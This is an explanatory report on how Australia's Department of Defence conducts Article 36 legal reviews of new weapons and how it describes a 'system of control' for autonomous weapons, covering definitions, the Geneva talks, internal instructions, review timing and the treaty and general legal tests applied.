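# Australia's legal reviews of new weapons and its system of control for autonomous weapons

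## The legal duty to review new weapons, and the terms used in Australia

An Article 36 review is a state's legal check of whether international law would allow its armed forces to use a new weapon. The review is required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Australia has joined that treaty, so the duty falls on its Department of Defence and its armed forces, the Australian Defence Force or ADF (together, "Defence").

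Since 2019 Australia has also cited the review at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that pick their own targets. It has described the review as one of a series of human controls that runs from government policy to evaluation after an attack, and it calls the whole series a "system of control". Both the review and the system are based on international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on conduct in armed conflict, which soldiers and Defence documents usually call the law of armed conflict.

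### The words of Article 36

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that binds that state. The article does not define its key terms, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) points out, and it prescribes no method for the review. Lawyers therefore rely on commentary, above all *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

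"Study, development, acquisition or adoption" covers a weapon's whole path into service. Lawand reads "study" as starting when a weapon is first conceived. She wants further reviews as prototypes appear, and one at the latest before the state signs a production contract, partly because a state that learns late that a weapon is unlawful may have spent years funding something it cannot use. Buchan agrees about the starting point but thinks an early review can be light. He also counts research that a state commissions from a company or a university as the state's own study. "Acquisition" includes weapons bought off the shelf. The buyer must review these itself, and the maker's assurances or another state's conclusions are not enough. This is relevant to Australia, which buys many of its weapons abroad.

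"New" means new to the state, so a missile that an ally has fielded for twenty years is new to Australia when Australia first considers buying it. An old weapon also needs a fresh review if somebody modifies it, or if the state joins a treaty that might affect its legality. It is less clear how much modification requires a review. Buchan's threshold is a material change, which would exclude making a drone lighter to save fuel but include altering software that guards a state's own networks so that it can pursue an enemy onto the enemy's networks. He concludes that weapons using artificial intelligence need no continuous review, whereas Australia's 2024 review guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. His threshold looks hard to apply to a system that keeps learning after it enters service, since nobody may notice when the change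 becomes material.

The phrase "weapon, means or method" covers more than weapons. Defence's 2005 instruction, which Lawand cites, defined a weapon as "an offensive or defensive instrument of combat used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten", and included targeting devices. A "means" of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan gives the example of Lavender, a system Israel used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets in Gaza. Human analysts vetted its suggestions and higher-level intelligence officers made the final decision on whom to target, but Buchan thinks the software still needed a review. Software that only helps an aircraft navigate would not need one. A "method" is the general way in which a force uses a weapon, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking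 with a swarm of drones. Australia accepts that a cyber capability can also need review in certain circumstances, according to a position reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal.

A review must determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". Poison is prohibited in all circumstances because there is no lawful way to use it. Most weapons are prohibited only in some. Because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, the reviewer considers its normal or expected use and need not anticipate every misuse. Lawand's example of a weapon prohibited in some circumstances is one with a very wide destructive radius, which a force could hardly fire at targets among a concentration of civilians without breaking the law. A reviewer can still approve such a weapon with conditions, which go into the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when and how they may use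 force). For autonomous weapons, these conditions may matter more than the approval itself.

On Buchan's reading, a weapons review must consider human rights law and environmental law as well as IHL. It doesn't have to consider ethics, cost or military usefulness, though a state may choose to examine them.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, yet by a 2019 count that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 were known to review their weapons. The United States, which has not joined, reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law (the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice) obliges it to. The ICRC argues that even states outside the Protocol must review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for the law. Buchan accepts a narrower version of this duty, under which states must check a weapon against IHL alone before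 it reaches the battlefield. The dispute does not affect Australia's own duty, but it does affect Australia's hopes of persuading other states to adopt its model, because legal review is a central part of that model and would be demanding for states that have never conducted one.

### Four rules a weapon must be able to obey

Four legal rules come up so often that they need explaining before the tests a reviewer applies. Australia's *International Humanitarian Law and Targeting* (2002), a working paper for an earlier set of weapons talks, explains how the ADF handles most of them.

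The rule of distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Buchan borrows an example of two soldiers to show how much this depends on the circumstances. A soldier who hears rustling in a dense wood and fires blindly into it has probably made an unlawful, indiscriminate attack. A soldier who is crossing enemy territory, has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that wood, and fires when she hears movement there probably has not.

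Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Forces must not attack if the harm they expect to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For example, a mortar in a crowded town is a lawful target, but destroying it with a bomb that would flatten the street is very likely illegal, even if the commander has no other weapon. No formula settles closer cases. When it ratified the Protocol, Australia declared that it measures the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it, and that a commander can reasonably be expected to weigh only the information available at the time. In the 2002 paper, Australia called it "probably undecided" whether the proportionality assessment must allow for a weapon's malfunctioning or for human error. With a weapon that recognises its targets by software, the chance of a mistake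 is a large part of what a commander would want to weigh.

Precautions in attack are the steps a force must take to spare civilians, even when the expected harm would not be excessive. The force must do whatever is feasible in the circumstances. For example, an air crew on its way to bomb a fuel depot may learn that civilians have just arrived there, and ADF practice allows an attack to be suspended or cancelled because of new intelligence like this. Australia also warns civilians beforehand when the tactical situation permits.

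The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants from injuries that serve no military purpose. For example, Buchan writes that a reviewer should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack structures and unoccupied vehicles, but forbid it to attack people. The customary rule that the ICRC has identified is a little looser, and permits incendiary weapons against combatants when using a less harmful weapon is not feasible.

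The suffering a weapon causes depends heavily on its design, so a reviewer can judge much of it in advance from wound studies and test firings. Distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on where and when the weapon is used, so commanders ordinarily judge them at the time. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the people who design, test and review it have to settle some of what the commander used to judge.

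### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, in simple terms, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. States have not agreed on a definition. For a 2014 meeting of experts, the ICRC defined these systems as weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. An article in the Australian Army's journal, *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, compares this definition with two other approaches. The US Department of Defense separates autonomous, human-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, sorts weapons by whether a human is in the loop, on the loop (watching) or out of it.

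Most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude the ordinary armed drone, since a person steers it and fires its weapons from a distance. Supervised machines are harder to classify. Israel's Iron Dome, as Buchan describes it, detects incoming rockets, predicts which ones will hit populated areas and makes the final decision to intercept. It appears to meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and it has been in service for years. But if the definition requires a machine to make complex decisions of its own in a changing environment, autonomous weapons did not yet exist when the Army article appeared. The article says both that weapons with significant autonomy in attack are already in use and that fully autonomous weapons do not exist.

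Usage within Australia is no more consistent. In the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a subcommittee took the view that autonomous weapons generally keep a human in or on the loop, and used "lethal" autonomous weapons for those that select and attack targets independently. The ICRC uses "autonomous weapons" to mean nearly the opposite of what the subcommittee meant by the term.

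The definition of an autonomous weapon would determine what a future ban or restriction covers, so a state with air defences like Iron Dome has strong reason to prefer a narrow definition.

### The Geneva talks and "meaningful human control"

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. In May 2014, 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks since 2017 (Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*). Its mandate comes from the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, according to the 2019 chair's summary for the UN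 GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Despite its name, the group is open to any CCW state, which can send diplomats, lawyers and officers.

The group decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement. The Australian campaign group SafeGround, in *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), accuses a handful of states of abusing this rule to obstruct the talks. But the Australian government told the other CCW members that it still thought the convention was equipped to deal with new weapons technologies (Australia, 2025).

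Much of the argument in Geneva is about "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from a British campaign group also called Article 36. At a CCW meeting, Article 36 (2015) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons because they would not allow such control "over every individual attack". The Army article divides the idea into three parts: the operator makes an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon; the operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the act is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made real control possible.

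People who use the phrase disagree about its legal standing. Some regard it as a new principle, equal to distinction and proportionality, because they think the old principles are inadequate for machines. Others hold that a commander who obeys existing law will exercise human control anyway when deciding whether to send the weapon. The Army article takes the second view of the law but still supports putting the phrase into Australia's national policy. The disagreement seems to be mainly about where control has to happen.

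Australia looks for control across a weapon's whole life, whereas the campaign group looks for it in each attack. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Sanders (2024), a former Australian Army legal officer, gives the example of a rifle. By the time a soldier fires one, other people have chosen it, tested it, checked its legality, trained the soldier and set the limits on its use.

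### The Australian bodies and papers

Several Australian bodies share this work. The Australian Department of Defence's internal rules oblige staff to involve Defence Legal, the department's legal arm, whenever they study, develop or buy a new or materially modified weapon. The Army, Navy and Air Force use the weapons. Defence's science and technology group supplies technical knowledge and research, and its acquisition organisation buys the equipment and deals with contractors. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade handles the diplomacy, but the participants' list of the UN GGE on LAWS (2019) also includes Defence officials and a lawyer from the Attorney-General's Department in Australia's delegation to Geneva.

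In 2018, Australia explained to the expert group how it reviews weapons in a working paper, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, which is listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its 2019 companion paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, places the review within the longer chain of controls.

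## Who reviews Australian weapons, and when a review must begin

Lawyers in the Directorate of Operations and International Law, part of Defence Legal in the Australian Department of Defence, write the country's Article 36 reviews. They depend on someone on a project to recognise that a piece of equipment is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare, and to ask for advice while Defence can still change the design or the contract. Most of the internal rules exist to make sure this happens.

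### The directorate and the force of its advice

The directorate seems to have been called the "Directorate of Operations and Security Law" until a few years ago. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *List of participants* (2019) places an Australian delegate, Commander Sarah-Jane White, in a directorate of that name. Damian Copeland, an Army lawyer, reviewed a range of new weapons while working in a directorate of the same name in Canberra, according to the Australian National University's page on his doctoral research, *Damian Copeland*. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Directorate of Operations and International Law convened an expert meeting in Sydney in April 2024, chaired by Copeland, by then a colonel. Since the same kind of work appears under both names, this is very probably one office that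 Defence renamed between 2019 and 2024, though Defence may have moved some duties in or out of it at the same time.

Project teams request the reviews. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020), a set of internal rules, requires Defence staff to involve Defence Legal. Contractors have the same duty only if their contracts include it. A company that designs a drone with its own money therefore has no duty to involve Defence Legal, and an Australian government lawyer might first look at the drone when Defence is already choosing between suppliers.

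A weapons review is a kind of legal advice. Defence's rule on these reviews is part of a general instruction on legal services, for which the department's Chief Counsel, its senior lawyer, is responsible. The advice presumably goes back to the people who asked for it, to inform their upcoming decision.

The legal force of a weapons review varies among other countries. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) collected nine governments' accounts of their review procedures, not including Australia's, in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*. Belgium's review commission only advises the Chief of Defence, who usually follows its advice. In Germany the legal assessment is binding unless overruled. In the Netherlands an advisory commission sends its opinion to the Minister of Defence, whose decision binds all the armed forces.

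Australia's published rules make the review compulsory but are less clear about the effect of a negative finding. The government partly filled that gap in *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), where it undertook not to deploy a capability that "cannot be used in accordance with Australia's international law obligations". Read literally, the promise covers only weapons with no lawful use, so a weapon with a single lawful use could go into service with conditions attached. German reviewers require a sufficiently broad range of realistic operations in which the forces could use the weapon lawfully. This approach seems better suited to autonomous weapons, because almost any machine that picks its own targets has some lawful use, even if only against warships on an empty stretch of sea.

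Countries also differ in who sits on the reviewing body. Belgium's commission, chaired by a lawyer, has six permanent members, including a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology. Germany convenes a steering group from several parts of its defence ministry. The Australian rules direct staff to a legal office, which has to gather technical and medical knowledge from elsewhere in Defence. A single office is easier to approach and can build up experience across reviews, but its lawyers depend heavily on what a project team chooses to tell them. That is probably tolerable for a new rifle round, whose effects a laboratory can measure. With target-recognition software, the project team may be the only people who know where it fails.

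The directorate has tried to learn from other governments through a series of meetings. The first was in Sydney in March 2023. The second, in April 2024, brought together experts from eight states, including New Zealand and Norway. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third, which the Australian government convened in Geneva with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security.

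### From OPS 44-1 to AG7

Australia ratified Additional Protocol I in 1991 but, according to Australian Defence Magazine, formally instituted legal reviews of new weapons only in 2005. A Defence instruction from that year, OPS 44-1, included targeting devices in its definition of a weapon. On 25 July 2020 Defence cancelled a later instruction, AG2 ("Legal review of new weapons"), and moved its subject into AG7, the general instruction on legal services. The department's secretary, Greg Moriarty, and the Chief of the Defence Force, General Angus Campbell, signed the set of instructions that includes AG7.

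Defence later released the text under freedom of information law, after removing everything it considered irrelevant to the request. The part on weapons is only a few lines long. Staff must involve Defence Legal at "all formal decision gates" for any planned study, development, adoption or acquisition. The legal review must come before a new or materially modified weapon enters service. Staff must consult a separate document, the Defence Legal Review of New Weapons Guide, for the detail.

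It is hard to know whether the move from AG2 to AG7 helped. An officer who runs a software project and doesn't think of her software as a weapon would have had little reason to open an instruction about new weapons, but she might well read one about when to call a lawyer. However, weapons became the fifth item in a list of matters that need legal advice, and the important details went into a separate guide that she would have to look up. Pages that appear to come from the Guide reproduce Article 36 and end with a list of the treaties that bind Australia, from an 1868 declaration on explosive bullets to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions.

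AG7's stated period of effect ended on 25 July 2023. The treaty duty does not depend on an instruction, and Australia has continued to describe legal review as its current practice. In an August 2025 submission, the Australian Government told the UN that it reviews new weapons, including those that use AI, "during study, development, acquisition or adoption". The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, also contains newer wording on timing for AI in weapon systems. AG7 is therefore best read as a record of how Defence arranged the gates in 2020, and parts of it, such as the clause on contractors, may have changed since.

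### Is it a weapon, and is it new?

Before AG7 applies, someone has to decide that the equipment is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and that it is new or materially modified. Both decisions are easy for a new artillery shell, but harder for software and for old equipment to which Defence has added something.

Targeting software is a means of warfare if it directly affects a force's ability to attack, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as "directly". Of the uses of AI that Defence describes in its 2026 policy, scheduling maintenance clearly falls outside this definition and proposing targets falls inside it. Software that sorts large volumes of data for a tactical commander is harder to classify. If it only makes a map easier to read, it resembles the navigation software that Buchan would leave out of a review. If commanders choose targets from whatever it highlights, it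 comes close to Israel's Lavender, which he would include.

The same program can also come to need a review without any change to its code, if a headquarters starts using it differently. German reviewers decide such cases individually, and may review a dual-use system if its intended use clearly contributes to the conduct of warfare. This is sensible, but a reviewer who looks only at intended use will miss a change in actual use unless somebody reports it.

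Adding a sensor to an existing drone mostly raises the question of whether the modification calls for a new review. An unarmed surveillance drone that gets a better camera for landing in fog needs no new review. If the new sensor passes target positions directly to an artillery battery, the drone has become part of an attack, and its owners ought to consider whether it is a means of warfare. On an armed drone, an infrared sensor that detects vehicles by their heat could replace the picture the operator used to rely on. That would change how the weapon distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones, which an earlier review must have relied on.

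From this example follows a practical test of "materially modified", which is whether the change would alter an answer the lawyers gave in the earlier review. This is close to Buchan's threshold of a material change. A project officer can apply the test only if she has the earlier review and can see what it assumed about targets, ranges and operators.

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expected the first autonomous weapons to be existing conventional weapons with AI or simpler programming added. Their example is the M113, an armoured personnel carrier that the ADF and BAE Systems were testing for "optionally manned" operation. They argue that some components need no review and that lawyers should concentrate on particular aspects of the weapon. For the M113, this would naturally mean whatever takes over from the crew.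 Software that only drives the vehicle does little more than navigate, but if it also finds targets for a gun, the vehicle's age does not matter to the review.

A software update may be the hardest of these cases because it can leave no visible trace. If engineers retrain a target-recognition program on a larger set of images, it keeps its name, its purpose and almost all its code, but it may now recognise some vehicles better and others worse. An engineer might call this routine maintenance, but a lawyer would want to know whether the program has started to mistake farm machinery for armoured vehicles. The size of the update doesn't show this, so the useful evidence is a comparison of test results before and after.

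When Defence buys equipment off the shelf, the design is already finished, and the reviewer must often work with what the manufacturer is willing to disclose. Belgian reviewers always ask for the manufacturer's technical description, may run their own tests, and may use other states' test results. Australia's lawyers could save time by doing the same.

Operations abroad can leave much less time for a review. Belgian forces sometimes have to use another state's ammunition during operations. If the review commission cannot meet in time, a legal adviser checks whether the law might forbid any uses of it. Australian forces often operate beside American ones and could easily face the same need. A rule that requires review before "introduction into service" fits this case poorly, because a unit that borrows ammunition for a week has hardly introduced it into service. The treaty's word "adoption"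 arguably does cover such borrowing.

Joint development with allies is likely to produce more cases of this kind. The Parliament of Australia's chapter on autonomous weapons says the government's 2023 Defence Strategic Review called for advanced technologies, including AI and hypersonic weapons, under AUKUS, Australia's security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country would have to decide for itself when its own study of a shared weapon had begun. If Australia waits for a finished product from its partners, it loses the early influence joint development was supposed to offer.

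Under AG7, staff must first judge for themselves what is new and what is material. Belgium leaves more of this judgment to lawyers. Anyone responsible for a weapons programme must notify the head of the defence ministry's legal department as soon as possible, and the legal department decides whether the item is a weapon. The 2026 policy moves Australia some way towards the Belgian arrangement for AI in weapon systems, since staff must now seek legal advice to find out whether they need a review.

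### Which gate

A decision gate is a point at which a project needs approval to continue. The best-known gates in large Australian purchases have been "first pass", when the government agrees to examine particular options in detail, and "second pass", when it approves the purchase. Defence has further internal gates. AG7's phrase "all formal decision gates" covers all of these, and it applies to a study that Defence has only planned.

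A single review would be unsatisfactory because the lawyer learns more about the weapon as it becomes harder to change. At the start of a study, nobody knows much about the weapon, but Defence can change almost anything. Just before the weapon enters service, the lawyer has test results, a manual and perhaps a training plan, but the contract and design are fixed. Germany deals with this by allowing a review to proceed in phases as the weapon is developed, and its steering group can intervene in procurement during that time.

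Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, divides the work in a similar way. In his "informative" stage, lawyers explain Australia's obligations to the people who will design the weapon. In the "determinative" stage, they decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in an armed conflict. In the "governance" stage, they monitor it during use. Copeland proposes these stages for states in general, but they help show what a project officer might reasonably want from each gate. At an early gate, she can ask which designs the law would rule out. When Defence invites tenders, she can ask which requirements to put to the bidders. She needs at least a provisional conclusion before the purchase is approved, and the final review and its conditions before the weapon enters service.

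AG7 set fixed points for review, but under Defence's 2026 policy the timing depends partly on legal advice. Personnel must seek this advice "at the earliest opportunity" during the study, development, acquisition or adoption of AI in a weapon system, and as required throughout the technology's life cycle. The purpose is to determine whether the project needs an Article 36 review and "at what stage/s".

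The "earliest opportunity" rule suits software better than fixed gates in one respect. A small software team may change its product every few weeks without passing through a formal gate, so a rule that depended on gates alone would miss most of its work. But "earliest opportunity" has no date. An officer who is still exploring an idea can honestly believe that the opportunity has not arrived, and schedule pressure can give an officer an incentive to believe this. A fixed gate leaves less room for dispute. Defence would do well to keep both rules, starting with the early conversation and using the gates to check that it took place.

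The new wording is also narrower in scope. It concerns AI "in a weapon system", which may exclude a program that recommends targets from a headquarters computer. The policy does restate Australia's duty to review all new weapons, means and methods of warfare, so a careful reader would still ask a lawyer about such a program, though a hurried one might not. AG7 made this mistake less likely because it referred to weapons, means and methods in the sentence that required staff to call Defence Legal.

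### When to ask again

A material modification or a new treaty can call for a fresh review. New information that casts doubt on the earlier conclusion can also call for one, even if the weapon itself has not changed. For example, reports from the field might show that a munition fails to explode more often than its tests suggested. In Belgium, a weapon can go through the whole process again if relevant information appears after the first advice, and the head of the legal department may reopen a case without waiting for a request.

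Dutch reviewers can also make their opinion conditional on a new review after a certain period. They can reopen an opinion on request or on their own initiative, and in 2015 they extensively modified one after doing so. A fixed date is a crude trigger, since a weapon may change a lot in its first six months and hardly at all in the next five years. But it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, which is a considerable advantage for software.

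Copeland wants governance to last for as long as an autonomous weapon is in service, which puts him in agreement with Australia's 2024 review guide and against Buchan. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because someone has to monitor a weapon's performance to know that a material change has occurred. The dispute is then mainly about whether that monitoring is part of the legal review. The answer affects the budget, because if monitoring is a legal duty, Defence must find people to do it for every such weapon.

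The first review is the best place to list which changes would require another review, such as a new class of target, different terrain, new training data or a fall in test scores below a stated level. An engineer can then apply the list without guessing what "materially" means. The list also has to remain in use when staff change, because under the 2026 policy a different official becomes accountable for an AI capability as it moves from acquisition into service.

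### The 2026 reorganisation of defence buying

Until recently, the body most often involved at these gates would have been the Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group, which bought and maintained most of the ADF's equipment. In December 2025 the government announced that it would merge this group with the two groups responsible for guided weapons and naval shipbuilding. The new body was to begin as a Defence Delivery Group in July 2026 and become a separate Defence Delivery Agency a year later.

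The merger does not itself change the gates for legal review, but it does change who must request one. The Secretary and the Chief of the Defence Force issued AG7 to the organisations they run, and it applied to "Defence personnel". If the new agency is separate from the department, its staff may not be Defence personnel in that sense. The 2026 policy names the Australian Submarine Agency separately as one of the organisations that must follow it, while the Australian Signals Directorate, which deals with signals intelligence and cyber operations, applies its own AI framework. The simplest solution would be to name the Delivery Agency in the policy too, and to write the duty to contact Defence Legal into the agency's operating rules before it starts to sign contracts.

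The treaty duty will bind Australia however the government arranges its agencies. The practical danger is that people in a new organisation, under pressure to buy faster, might assume that the department does the legal review after they have delivered the weapon.

### What a late review costs

A late review seldom ends in an outright ban. The Dutch record suggests that approval with conditions is more common. By 2017 the Netherlands had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions or restrictions. Its reviewers also gave the requesting office unfavourable findings early, so that it could withdraw the weapon or submit a different one. Once a contract is signed, withdrawal is expensive, so there is more pressure to rely on conditions instead.

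Suppose Defence has ordered several hundred loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Their software recognises armoured vehicles. The legal review does not begin until a few months before delivery, and the lawyers learn that the manufacturer has tested the software only in open desert. They can approve the munitions for use in desert. But the ADF wanted them for islands with thick vegetation and coastal villages, and the lawyers have no evidence that the software can tell an armoured vehicle from a truck there. Defence can pay for more tests, ask the manufacturer for new software, or keep a weapon that it cannot use where it expected to fight. A foreign manufacturer with larger customers may be slow to help. If the lawyers had seen the plan before the tender, Defence could have added a line to the requirements asking for tests in the right terrain.

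Copeland argues for early review in the interview that Australian Defence Magazine published in 2025. With conventional weapons under human control, he says, the legal risk usually comes from how people use them. When AI takes part in targeting, the risk becomes part of the system, so developers have to build in compliance from the start. He was promoting Lawful by Design, an initiative by the advisory firm Article 36 Legal (which has no connection with the British campaign group of nearly the same name). The firm wants purchasing agencies to demand evidence of compliance at the tender stage, and it stands to gain work if they do. His argument is still sound, because changing a requirement on paper is cheaper than changing a finished weapon, whether the requirement concerns law, weight or range.

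Early review can also waste time, because many studies never lead to a weapon and a full legal examination of each one would keep the reviewing office from other work. A short conversation at the start, with a record of the questions the project must answer by the next gate, takes much less time.

The least visible harm of a late review is to the lawyers' judgment. By then, a minister may have announced the purchase and a unit may be training for the weapon's arrival. The reviewer can still find the weapon unlawful, but the people around her need a different answer, and she can easily give them one by approving it with many conditions. The problem of using the weapon lawfully then passes to a commander in the field, who has to remember the conditions and has much less time to think.

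## The legal tests applied to a new weapon

Australia submitted *The Australian Article 36 Review Process* to the expert group's August 2018 session, according to *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. At the same session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty. This account of the tests relies on released Defence documents and on lawyers who have studied or done these reviews, not on the text of the 2018 paper, which may order or word some steps differently.

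In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Damian Copeland, writing as the ADF's director of operations and international law, describes four broad steps that states usually follow. Lawyers first decide whether the item needs a review. Next they look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts it. If there is none, they apply the general prohibitions, which cover the effects of any weapon. Finally, they may apply national policy, which can be stricter than the law.

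The middle two steps follow the same order as the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court looked first for a specific ban and then for a general one. *The obligation to respect and to ensure respect in all circumstances* (Massingham 2016), a doctoral thesis on Australia and weapons law, records that Defence lawyers had noticed this by 2001. The order also saves work, because a specific ban ends the review without any weighing of harm against military advantage, whereas the general prohibitions nearly always call for evidence and judgement.

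### The facts a reviewer needs

According to Massingham, the form that came with Defence's 2005 instruction on weapons reviews required staff to state the weapon's intended use, its intended effect on equipment and people, the reason for acquiring it and the injuries its normal use would probably cause. Staff also had to name other weapons that could do the same job, other forces that had the weapon or were considering it, and any evaluations from elsewhere.

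None of these questions is about accuracy or the environment, so they suit weapons whose main legal risk is the wound they cause. In January 2016 the reviewing directorate told Massingham that the instruction no longer reflected the lawyers' actual process, which was more comprehensive. She also thought that the instruction covered only weapons and left out means and methods of warfare. By 2021 that gap had closed, at least in how Australia described its practice. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) states that Australia commits to reviewing all new means and methods.

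The answer about intended use matters most, because the reviewer examines only the weapon's normal or expected use. If a project team writes "against armoured vehicles", the lawyer has little reason to study what the warhead does to infantry. A narrow answer makes approval easier, but the approval is then less useful if a unit later wants to use the weapon differently. A 2002 article that Massingham summarises recommended considering the intended use in various contexts, which would catch some of the uses a narrow answer leaves out. It also recommended considering what would happen if the weapon spread to other forces, a question closer to policy than to law.

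The team then has to support its answers. Buchan expects reviewers to understand test results, computer modelling, laboratory studies, health assessments and ballistics, although they need not be experts. They must know enough to notice when a test left something out.

### What the treaties forbid Australia to use

The treaty list in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction* (2020) has eighteen named entries, followed by one for all other treaty and customary rules that bind Australia. The table simplifies the entries most likely to end a review at once.

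| Entry on Defence's list | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1868 St Petersburg Declaration | Explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams |
| 1899 Hague Declaration on expanding bullets | Bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body |
| 1925 Geneva Protocol, 1972 and 1993 conventions | Chemical and biological weapons |
| 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by Australia |
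| 1995 protocol on blinding lasers | Laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently |
| 1997 Ottawa Convention | Mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off |
| 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions | Most munitions that scatter small bombs |

Other entries only restrict a weapon's use or deal with other matters. For example, the protocol on incendiary weapons limits where forces may use them, and the protocol on explosive remnants of war is mostly about clearing them after the fighting. The 1907 convention on submarine mines, an early rule for weapons that act with nobody present, requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it.

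The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are the clearest reason Australia needs its own review. The United States has joined neither, so an American company can lawfully supply the American army with a munition that Australia must refuse. An Australian lawyer could learn a lot about the munition's effects from a favourable American review, but the review would not cover these two bans. Australia does not seem to be reconsidering the landmine ban, as it told the other CCW states in 2025 that it had reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" at the Ottawa Convention's review conference the previous November.

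Even an outright ban requires interpretation, because each treaty defines what it covers. The Ottawa Convention covers mines that a person sets off, so it leaves out most anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier fires by wire. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target object, and has electronic devices that destroy or disable it if it fails to explode. The exemption therefore depends partly on the submunition's ability to find a target for itself. A reviewer who went by the weapon's name, or by the fact that it releases smaller weapons, could reach the wrong conclusion.

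Some bans have also depended on the kind of war. According to a 2002 Australian Parliament report on an amendment to widen the scope of the CCW, the convention's protocols on undetectable fragments, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers then restricted Australia only in international armed conflicts, while its amended protocol on mines also covered internal ones. Massingham cites an argument that the customary duty to review weapons applies in both kinds of conflict, since a weapon too inhumane for a war between states can hardly be acceptable in a civil war. A sensible reviewer would probably apply the stricter rules anyway, because Defence cannot know which kind of conflict the weapon will be used in.

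William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer whom Massingham discusses, says a review should also consider likely changes in the law. The reason is practical rather than legal, since a country that bought cluster munitions shortly before joining the 2008 convention banning them then had to destroy them.

### Tests that apply to every weapon

If no treaty bans the weapon, the lawyer turns to the general prohibitions in Additional Protocol I. The released Defence pages cite its Article 35(2), the ban on unnecessary suffering. Under this article, the lawyer compares the injury the weapon causes with the military advantage it offers. The form's question about alternatives helps here, because the extra harm is hard to justify if an existing weapon would put a soldier out of action just as well with a less severe wound.

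The injury a weapon causes is difficult to weigh precisely against its military advantage. In the late 1990s the ICRC ran the SIrUS Project, which tried to determine from medical evidence which weapons cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Doctors can measure wounds but not how much military advantage would justify a worse one. The difficulty is greater for unfamiliar kinds of injury. An ICRC expert meeting in 2001 concluded that reviews must be especially rigorous and multidisciplinary when a weapon injures by something other than explosives, projectile force or burns.

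The next test is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Article 51(4) describes two ways to fail: forces cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective, or they cannot limit its effects as the Protocol requires. A long-range rocket that its crew can aim only at a city in general fails in the first way. A contagious disease fails in the second, however carefully somebody releases it. A machine gun fired into a market is not indiscriminate by nature, because the gunner could have aimed at something else. The result can also depend on the surroundings. A rocket that lands within a kilometre of its aiming point cannot be directed at a single building in a town, but a force could lawfully fire it at a large airbase in a desert. Inaccuracy is therefore more likely to lead to conditions on a weapon's use than to a ban.

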